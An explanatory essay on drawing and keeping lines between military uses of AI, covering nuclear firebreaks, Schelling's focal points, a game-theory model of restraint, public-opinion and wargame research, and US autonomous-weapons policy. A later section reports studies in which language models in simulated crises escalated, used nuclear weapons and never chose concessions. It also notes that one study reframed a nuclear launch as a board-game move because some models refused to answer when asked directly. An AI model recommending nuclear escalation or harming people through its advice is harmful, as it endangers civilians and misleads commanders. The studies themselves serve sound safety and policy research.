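# Firebreaks between uses of AI: how the lines are drawn, how they erode, and whether they can be restored

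## What is a firebreak, and which lines between uses of AI are meant?

In strategy, a firebreak is a line that all sides recognise between kinds of action, so that crossing it is a distinct and visible decision. The best-known firebreak separates conventional from nuclear weapons. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) widely, but no one has settled the newer question of whether a similar line can separate its uses.

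In the American war on Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, and AI tools helped them synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites press accounts that one of these tools was Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military decision-making platform. Claude is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model that assesses intelligence for a headquarters can also draft a letter or write a computer program.

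One such model could do three jobs. In the first, it summarizes a day of intelligence reports in two pages. In the second, it uses the same reports to propose a building as a target, and an officer approves the strike. In the third, it sends the coordinates straight to an armed drone, which attacks. The software may be identical in all three, but the jobs differ in how much of the decision a person still makes.

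A line could fall before AI proposes targets, since an officer who reads a list of targets has already let the machine choose what to look at. It could fall before the attack, which is where Anthropic put it. Or it could depend on what the model can do and who may have it, regardless of the task.

### Where the word comes from

The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Wildland Fire Terms* describes a fire break as a natural or constructed barrier that stops or checks a fire, or that gives firefighters a control line to work from. It can be a river or a strip that a bulldozer has scraped down to bare soil. The break does not put the fire out, and in a strong wind the fire may jump it.

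Strategists borrowed the image in the early 1960s. Brodie (1965), in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, credited the first use he knew of to Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon analyst whose speech in February 1963 drew particular attention. The firebreak was the distinction between using nuclear weapons and not using them, and its advocates saw no other practical distinction on which to base limits in war. Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, traces it to the perception that nuclear weapons are so destructive that they differ in kind from other weapons, and calls a firebreak "wide" or "robust" when a country's leaders are quite reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The strategist Herman Kahn thought that even a nuclear war could contain further firebreaks, such as a choice on both sides to spare cities.

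Unlike a strip of bare soil, a firebreak in war works only on people who believe in it. Brodie held that the opponent has to believe in any firebreak about as much as one's own side does. Soviet theorists of his day apparently did not, and the mismatch has lasted. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Nuclear Escalation Scenarios*, Washington places its firebreak at nuclear weapons of any sort, while Russian doctrine treats the smaller ones as a further option on a continuum.

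Not every difference can serve as a firebreak. The firebreak's advocates refused to draw the line at the size of a nuclear weapon because an enemy could mistake a small bomb for a larger one, or pretend to, and reply with something bigger still. A line between using nuclear weapons and not using them leaves much less room for that kind of error.

### Lines by use and lines by capability

A use threshold is a line that depends on what people use an AI system for, such as selecting targets or launching nuclear weapons. Anthropic, for example, declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Department of Defense rejected those limits on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

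An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. That person may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. A weapon's appearance or use of AI doesn't determine whether it is autonomous. A remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) therefore focuses on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and argues that they carry distinct risks, including poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings.

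A decision-support system proposes targets, assessments or options while a person formally decides. Claude's reported work inside Maven fits this description. The Asser Institute's *Decision Support Systems and Human Machine Interaction* records a conference session at which the researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished these systems from decision-making systems, which can connect to the physical means of carrying out a decision. On that view, a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon may use the same model and differ in whether it has that connection.

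Much of the diplomacy has concerned only autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that the lessons from those talks on oversight, legal compliance and accountability also apply to decision support, but that decision support raises further issues which the talks have missed or barely explored. *AI companies and the 99 lethal autonomous weapons myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the gains in combat effectiveness seem to come from automated systems that support conventional weapons, so a promise to stay out of fully autonomous weapons still permits most military uses of AI. This is an interpretation of current practice, not a measurement, though the reported uses of AI in Iran are consistent with it.

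These lines depend on human control, which means a person's real ability to understand, decide on and stop a use of force. Official texts also say "human judgment", and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) uses "meaningful human control". An officer who signs off a target without the time or information to question it has authority but very little control. Automation bias, the tendency to overtrust a machine and stop looking for its errors, has the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the classic counterexample of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer who saw a computer warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983, correctly judged it to be a malfunction, and reported it as one. Control comes in degrees, and *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) places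 the sharing of choices between people and machines on a spectrum.

A capability threshold depends on what an AI model can do, not on what anyone intends to do with it. Suppose a developer decides in advance that any model able to break into well-defended computer networks without expert help will need stricter safeguards. It tests each new model before release and finds one that can do this. The developer can then apply the threshold through access tiers, which are classes of users allowed a given version of the model or a given set of its functions. The public gets a version that refuses to write attack code, while security teams the developer has vetted get the full version because they need to find the flaws attackers would exploit and fix them.

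A use threshold leaves the model unchanged and depends on how the user behaves, or on someone monitoring the user. A capability threshold takes effect before any use, but it also hinders harmless users. The two can be combined. According to CIGI, Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons was to last only until the company's models could meet a certain standard, which attaches a capability condition to a line about use.

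Restricting who can use an AI system does not by itself restrict what they use it for. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The classified networks limit who can reach these systems, but the phrase "lawful operational use" alone does not separate writing a summary from drawing up a list of targets, as long as both are lawful.

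### What a line can do

A line can limit harm, slow escalation or signal intent, but a line that does one of these may not do the others. The access tiers for the model that can break into networks, for example, limit harm if they keep its dangerous functions away from criminals, even if no foreign government knows about them. But if a rival state doesn't know about the tiers, they may signal nothing to it, and they may not slow a crisis.

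A firebreak slows escalation because someone has to stop and make a separate decision before taking the next step, which gives diplomats time. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that too much AI in military decisions can cause unintended engagements and leave less room for a timely diplomatic way out.

Yet a line can slow escalation without preventing a great deal of harm below it. Brodie complained that the more confidence both sides have in the nuclear firebreak, the less restrained they are in committing ever larger conventional forces. He also argued that Soviet leaders retreated quickly in the Cuban crisis of 1962 apparently because they thought any fighting with the United States was extremely dangerous, and that they might have held out longer if they had trusted in a firebreak. Part of this applies directly to AI, since a line at full autonomy doesn't limit how many strikes officers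 approve with a machine's help.

A side can signal that it intends to cross the line without crossing it. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record prepared by unknown drafter, February 7* (1963) records what Enthoven told a group of military planners in February 1963. He disliked the Davy Crockett and other short-range nuclear weapons because they were vulnerable at the front and "symbolic of intent" to go nuclear from the outset. He wanted special nuclear forces, separate from the conventional ones, that would "stay lost" but alert while a conventional war went on.

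*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how frontier models behave in simulated nuclear crises, scores threats to use nuclear weapons differently from their use. Its escalation ladder ends in strategic nuclear war, at a value of 1,000. A threat of strategic nuclear attack has a value of 850 or 950, but until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon (450 or above), it counts for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat (350) when territory is calculated. A player can therefore threaten a great deal without the full consequences. The designers wrote this rule to preserve the firebreak, which they credit to Kahn rather than Enthoven. The rule is therefore an assumption of the game, not evidence that real governments discount threats in this way.

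Promises about AI can be similar. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control over nuclear weapons, though the agreement alone does not change either side's equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* interprets the agreement as showing a shared interest in avoiding inadvertent war.

### Why AI is a hard case

A nuclear warhead is a distinct object, and its explosion leaves little doubt about which side of the line the attacker is on. A general-purpose AI model is less distinct and less conspicuous. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists command and control, intelligence, advanced autonomy, logistics and training among the military applications of AI. One model could serve several of these purposes, so a state that gave up a model to end its use in targeting would also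 lose its use in logistics. The boundary between advice and action is also moving. Foreign Policy expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, systems that take actions themselves, over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

AI also improves by degrees. There are many intermediate models between one that helps a skilled attacker a little and one that replaces him, and whoever sets a capability threshold has to pick a point in that range. A rival may pick another point or dispute the measurement, much as an enemy might have disputed the size of a bomb. The meaning of "AI" also shifts. People once thought that a computer able to win at chess, and later at Go, would be intelligent, but after programs had done it, people saw them as ordinary computing. A rule about "AI" could therefore stop applying to a machine that hasn't changed.

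Finally, outsiders can see very little of how an attack was decided. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in an individual attack. Two drones of the same make may differ only in their software, and the damage from a strike does not show whether an officer weighed the target for an hour or approved it in seconds. A government that cannot tell whether its opponent has crossed a line has no good way to reciprocate restraint.

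### Barriers inside a command system

Some writers use "firebreak" for a device or procedure within one side's own systems. The European Leadership Network's project *Firebreaks*, run with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, uses the term for specific safeguards against the worst harms of AI in nuclear operations. In 2024 the US Congress affirmed that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions. The project's organisers call that policy necessary but insufficient because it cannot prevent every kind of accident.

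A technical barrier of this sort limits harm if it stops a false alarm from reaching the people who order a launch, whether or not an opponent knows the barrier exists. A firebreak between kinds of action, however, works only if the opponent recognizes it.

Technical separation can nonetheless help create that recognition. According to *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states long kept the systems that warned of nuclear attack apart from those that supported conventional war. An enemy in a conventional war had little reason to strike the nuclear warning systems, because doing so would have brought no conventional advantage and would have signaled that a nuclear attack was coming. This separation produced a perceived firebreak between conventional and nuclear war.

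American plans now point the other way. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems used to warn of attack and to decide on and order nuclear use. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for a joint command network has five lines of effort, the fourth of which is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI is to help commanders using the network make sense of incoming information. If one network served both conventional and nuclear forces, an enemy trying only to blind the conventional forces might also damage the nuclear warning system, and the defender would have to guess which one the enemy had meant to attack.

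## What makes a line hold when each side could gain by crossing it?

Rivals can settle on a limit without signing anything, or even talking, if one limit stands out to both of them. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, made this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He called the process tacit bargaining, in which each side shows, by what it does and what it conspicuously avoids doing, which limits it will accept as long as the other side accepts them too. Whether either side then keeps to the limit depends on what it could gain or lose by crossing it.

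### Why rivals settle on simple lines

Schelling asked a group of people, mostly from New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Such a choice is now called a focal point. The booth works because each person expects the other to think of it, even though many other places would be just as good for a meeting. This group probably thought of it because trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central, and people from another city might have picked somewhere else.

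Enemies who want to keep a war limited have a similar problem, except that each would also prefer a limit that favours its own side. Schelling thought they would tend to settle on a limit, such as a river, a border or a type of weapon, that is simple and differs in kind from the alternatives. One of his examples was poison gas in the Second World War. Two enemies who can't talk can both understand a rule of no gas without explanation, but they have no way to agree on how much gas to allow, where and against whom.

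A limit of degree is also easy to exceed in small steps. Suppose two states both understood that AI could propose up to 100 targets a day, and in a hard week one of them approves 104. The 104th target is no different in kind from the 100th, and the other state would look foolish if it abandoned the arrangement over four targets. It will more likely go to 110 itself. After a few months nobody knows what the limit is. A rule against any attack without a person's approval has no number to raise, at least as written.

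Concessions work the same way, because a side that gives ground has to persuade its opponent that it will stop, and this is easier at a river than in the middle of a field. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling stressed that these stopping places need no moral or military logic. The Yalu River, on the border between Korea and China, could limit the air war in Korea because both sides could see it and each knew that the other could.

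By this standard, some lines between uses of AI are much better candidates than others. "No AI system may launch nuclear weapons" is simple and contains no number. "A person approves every attack" sounds just as simple, but human control comes in degrees, so the rule marks less of a difference in kind than it seems to. A capability threshold is one point on a scale, and it needs something else, such as a test that all sides accept, to make that point stand out.

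### A state that is losing

A common objection is that a convention cannot restrain a state facing defeat. A government whose army is collapsing, and which expects the enemy to depose it, has little to lose if the enemy drops its limits too.

Schelling's argument partly explains why a losing government might not cross the line. The government can foresee that its opponent will treat a crossing as a change in the war, not just one more strike, and that harm to itself will follow. But this deters the government only if the opponent can still do something worse to it, and if it expects to still exist when that happens. A recognisable line can even give a desperate government a reason to cross, because crossing is the clearest available way to show that the war has become more dangerous for everyone.

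*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* applies a version of this objection to AI. Its author, Michael Horowitz, argues that the risks nuclear-armed states take with AI will depend on how confident they are in their second strike, their ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing its missiles and leaders in the first hour has a reason to automate its reply, while one that is sure of its second strike can wait for people to check a warning.

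The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War, without AI. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If no one responded, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to pass on the order. Researchers disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz also cautions that the use of AI in nuclear systems is too new for anyone to test his argument against evidence. His argument is still a plausible reason to expect a promise about AI to be weakest in the states that feel most vulnerable.

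Both sides can know from a convention where to stop, but they also need a reason to stop there. The reason usually proposed is that a state that crosses the line now loses the other side's restraint later.

### The value of future restraint: an illustration

A repeated game shows when that loss is large enough. The numbers below are invented and do not describe any real pair of states.

In every period, two states each decide whether to stay behind a line, such as a rule that a person must approve each attack. If both stay behind it, each gets a payoff of R. If one secretly lets its drones attack without approval while the other holds back, it gets T, which is larger than R. If both cross, each gets P, which is smaller than R because neither has an advantage and each faces the other's drones. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much the next period counts compared with this one.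 In each period the other side detects a secret crossing with probability q, and once it does, both cross for good.

A state that crosses gains T − R in that period. If its rival catches it, it loses R − P in every period afterwards. A loss in the next period counts d times as much as a loss today, a loss in the period after that counts d² times as much, and so on, which adds up to d(R − P)/(1 − d). The state bears this loss with probability q. Restraint therefore holds if q times the loss is at least as large as the gain:

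q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The table starts from R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8, and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Gain from crossing | Loss if caught | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| T = 9 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| T = 12 | 9 | 8 | unattainable |
| T = 5, but d = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| T = 5, but R = 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

With T = 12, a state gains more than it loses by crossing, even if its rival is certain to find out, because the gain in a single period exceeds everything the state could lose later. Better monitoring can't make that line hold, so the gain would have to be smaller or the penalty larger.

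The last two rows describe a state that is losing. It may doubt that it will survive into later periods, which lowers d. At d = 0.5, restraint holds only if detection is certain, and below 0.5 it fails even then. Or the war may be going so badly that the state gains less from restraint. Lowering R from 3 to 2 triples the detection chance needed. The objection about defeat is therefore correct only for some values, and a government that is losing slowly may still have reason to hold back. A known deadline is worse, because in a period that both sides know is the last, crossing brings no later loss and each side always gains by it.

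Schelling's preference for simple lines also fits the formula. To detect a crossing, the rival must notice it and be sure that it counts as one. A state caught at 104 targets can claim that the limit was always about 105, so a vague line lowers q even when the rival sees everything. Many lines between uses of AI are vague in this way, and crossings are also hard to see from outside.

False alarms also make the line harder to hold. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in each period that a false alarm ends mutual restraint for good. Restraint is then worth less, because it may collapse even if neither side crosses the line. At T = 5, for the line to hold, the chance that a real crossing ends restraint must be at least 0.45, up from 0.25 without false alarms.

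The game assumes that each side knows the payoffs and calculates correctly. Governments do neither reliably, and a leader who overestimates T or underestimates q may cross a line that should hold according to the formula.

### Why going back is harder

Neither side has to make the first move while both observe a line, but one of them must do so to restore it after both have crossed. Each now gets P = 1. If a state that holds back alone gets 0, returning to the line by itself lowers its payoff from 1 to 0 and raises its rival's from 1 to 5. Both would prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to the present situation, but the rival gets 5 for as long as the other side holds back alone.

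The state might accept a short loss if it thought the rival would follow. Mutual restraint from the next period onwards is worth 8 more than continued crossing, so a one-period loss of 1 is acceptable if the chance of the rival following is at least one in eight. But a state that gives up a weapon while its enemy keeps it may lose far more than 1. If holding back alone gave −5, for example because the enemy could use that period to destroy the state's air force, the chance would have to be at least three in four. Few governments have that much confidence in an opponent that has already crossed the line.

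The threat that protects a line also makes it harder to restore. In the game, both sides cross for good after a detection. If they returned to restraint after three periods, the line would be easier to restore, but the loss for crossing it would fall from 8 to about 3.9. At T = 5, the chance of detection needed for the line to hold would roughly double, to 0.51.

A crossing also changes what each side expects of the other. Before it, the line was the obvious place to stop, and each side could assume that the other saw it that way. Afterwards, both remember that someone crossed it. If they return to the line, they may have to make their unspoken understanding explicit and agree on a date so that neither has to pull back first.

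### What people tell researchers about crossing

A moral aversion to crossing would make a line more likely to hold by lowering T. A government that would be ashamed of a nuclear strike, or whose voters would punish it for one, gains less from ordering it. Researchers have tested this mainly for nuclear weapons, because the aversion to using them is the best known, and mainly on the general public.

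In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a laboratory where al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon. Different groups read different estimates of how likely each strike was to succeed. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, with few signs of a taboo, and that people mostly judge them by military usefulness.

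According to Press and colleagues, the reasons people gave for opposing nuclear use suggest that they worried mainly about setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is the reasoning of the repeated game, in which a side that crosses the line now loses the other side's restraint later. If most opponents reason this way, a line can survive without much moral feeling to support it, but it will be weaker wherever retaliation seems unlikely.

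In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. Respondents read about a war with Iran that the United States could end either by invading, and losing about 20,000 soldiers, or by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad and killing about 100,000 civilians. A little over half preferred the bomb, and nearly 60 percent would have approved if the president had used it. When the expected number of Iranian deaths rose to 2 million, almost half still preferred the bomb.

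Other experiments varied which country used nuclear weapons. A Lawfare article describes a series of surveys in the United States and India on scenarios such as a war with Iran or an attack on a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory. Some respondents read that their own government had used nuclear weapons, and others read that an allied or partner country had. Support was no lower when the foreign country used them, ranging from 37 to 54 percent.

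None of the targets in the surveys described in Lawfare had nuclear weapons, as the article points out, and neither did the al-Qaeda laboratory or Iran in the earlier experiments. The scenarios therefore left out direct nuclear retaliation, which is the main reason each side holds back in the repeated game. They are decent evidence that voters alone would not stop a president from using a nuclear weapon against an opponent who can't retaliate with one, but much weaker evidence about a leader who faces a nuclear-armed opponent, has hours of briefings and will live with the result.

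Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such studies give people fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They ran an experiment before the 2016 US presidential election using Donald Trump's statements in the media about nuclear weapons, so that respondents reacted to a live dispute in a highly polarised campaign. Their experiment has real political stakes, but it still measures how citizens react to a candidate's words, not what a president does.

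For AI, it matters whether people react to the damage an attack does or to the means used. Hoover Institution slides on cyber escalation (2019) describe this as a debate between effects-based and means-based thresholds. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider varied the means of attack in survey experiments with Americans. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they judged the damage to be comparable. The means alone made a difference, as a firebreak requires. It is an open question whether people would also distinguish a missile aimed by software from one aimed by an officer. They might excuse a machine's error more readily, or they might find the same deaths harder to forgive.

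### Wargames with people

In a wargame, people face a crisis and can respond to each other, which they can't do in a questionnaire. Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames to study drones. Teams of military officers and other security professionals had to respond after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. The aircraft had a crew in some games and was a drone in others. The teams tended to respond with less force when it was a drone.

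This suggests that professionals recognise the line between crewed and uncrewed aircraft without any treaty. The line can slow escalation after a loss. However, a government that expects a mild reaction may send drones where it would not risk a pilot, and so have more such incidents. The result also depends on nobody having died, so it is little guide to cases where a drone kills people on the other side, with or without an officer's approval.

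Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a larger wargame, with 580 players, about cyber operations and nuclear weapons. They varied whether a team could hack its opponent's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable. Teams that trusted their own cyber tools planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not push teams into immediate nuclear use. Vulnerability did encourage some teams to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it, which is closer to the case of Perimeter. In the repeated game, a new technology can raise T for the side that thinks it has the upper hand, even if the line stays where it was.

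Wargames are an imperfect guide to how leaders would act, because players know that nobody will die and that the exercise will soon end. They may take risks they would avoid in office, or copy the restraint they think experts expect of them. Comparing escalation between versions of the same game is more reliable than measuring its absolute amount, because the artificiality is the same in each version.

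### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put large language models in charge of the imaginary states. No government has announced that it will let a model make nuclear decisions, but a model that drafts options for a commander could influence what the commander considers normal. If the model treats crossing a firebreak as just another step in escalation, the options it drafts may present it that way too.

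*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, they chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from the neutral start. They also tended to get into arms races, but they rarely used nuclear weapons.

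These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. But part of the pattern predates these models. They cite earlier research that found heavily computerised wargames were more likely than others to lead to nuclear use, perhaps because the programs left out the non-material harms of war.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more demanding test for *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic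 nuclear attack. All-out strategic nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

All three of Payne's models described the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, but they usually took it anyway. They mostly stopped short of total nuclear war, a far higher threshold than the one at which governments have stopped since 1945. Schelling's argument explains how two sides come to recognise the same line, but recognising it was not enough to keep Payne's models from crossing it.

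The prospect of defeat mattered a great deal, at least for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games against other models. This fits the repeated game, in which restraint has no value in a final round. Payne cautions, though, that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. He also notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

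The rules of *AI Arms and Influence* also favoured escalation. Territory shifted towards the side that chose the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that held back while its opponent escalated would lose territory. The rules therefore made T large, and high rates of nuclear use are less surprising under them than in a crisis where a leader could settle for a draw. The incentives don't explain everything, however. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even symbolic ones, and they de-escalated only a quarter of the time after an opponent took a nuclear action.

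Payne offers two interpretations of the gap between models and governments. The models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban crisis of 1962. Or the human record may be misleading, since we have only about 80 years of it and can only observe crises that ended without nuclear use. In that case, the models might be a fair guide to what people would do under enough pressure. We can't tell from the experiment which interpretation is right, because no human players took part. But Payne cites an earlier US–China wargame in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts, which is some evidence for a real difference.

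Later tests have followed up Payne's result with different setups. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the problem to one decision. A model advises a state called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. A nuclear launch guarantees victory. Touchent presented the launch as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. He ran each combination of model, position and language 30 times. The table shows, for five of the nine models, the percentage of English-language runs in which the model launched.

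| Model | Alpha is losing | Neither is ahead | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Opus's behavior fits the objection about defeat almost exactly. It never launched unless Alpha was losing, and then it nearly always did. Haiku's behavior doesn't fit, and GPT-5.2 launched even when Alpha would have won anyway. Launching was the best move by design and nobody could retaliate, so the test measures only whether a model holds back when it has no strategic reason to, not whether it can be deterred.

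The language of the prompt could change how often a model launched. When Touchent gave Sonnet the same problem in Japanese, launches fell from 93 to 17 percent in the balanced position and from 40 percent to none in the winning one. In a further test with an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs that were not in the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. For the others, restraint that depends on the language of the reasoning is a poor basis for a firebreak, because an opponent cannot know whether it faces the restrained version.

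*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested many more situations but gave each less room to develop. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which state asked for advice and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose from five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 percent of its answers, the lowest share, and GLM did so in 23 percent, the highest. Both are Chinese models.

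Most of those answers were threats. GLM threatened nuclear force in 22 percent of its answers, while Gemini, the model that chose actual nuclear use most often, did so in only 1.9 percent. These much lower figures are not comparable with Payne's 95 percent, because Payne counted whole games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at any point, over many turns and with territory to win. Jensen and colleagues counted answers to individual questions, with no opponent to respond and nothing to win. A model that recommends restraint each time it is asked a single question might well still cross the line after twenty turns against an aggressive rival.

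The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers in three of the eight models. In otherwise identical scenarios, seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but their design cannot test whether they are.

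## Where do military rules draw lines between uses of AI?

Military rules draw their most detailed line between weapons that select their own targets and weapons whose targets a person selects. Nuclear-armed states have also made short promises that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Most rules set no threshold for software that only advises a commander.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

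The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the software is. A weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" counts as autonomous, even if it is "operator-supervised", meaning the operator can watch it and stop an attack in time. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

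The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but doesn't require anyone to steer it or approve each shot. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a certain area for an hour may therefore have exercised enough judgment.

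The firm part of the directive is its approval procedure. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and can keep attacks within the time and area the commander intends. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. By then, the weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and lawyers must have completed their review. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets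 differ substantially from what the officials approved.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant for autonomous operation. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects and not people. The third is supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The fourth is autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include jamming a radar. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or anything that is not a weapon system.

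In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The waiver clause doesn't define urgency or set an end date for waivers. A waiver lifts only the review requirements, so the rule on human judgment and the law of war still apply.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense, and the department can rewrite it. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but no revised text appears to have come out. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the department to notify it of any waiver, explain changes to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's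 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the review or to which weapons. Foreign governments therefore can't tell how often weapons fail the review, even though they can read the procedure.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to adopt a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons, but only against certain targets, such as objects that are military by their nature, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale. Users would have to keep them away from civilians, supervise them, and be able to step in and switch them off.

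Many states support this two-part structure in the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They disagree about which weapons to ban. Some would ban only weapons that cannot comply with the existing law of war, a much narrower ban than one on every autonomous weapon that targets people. The United States does not support a ban, and the CCW works by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote members that object.

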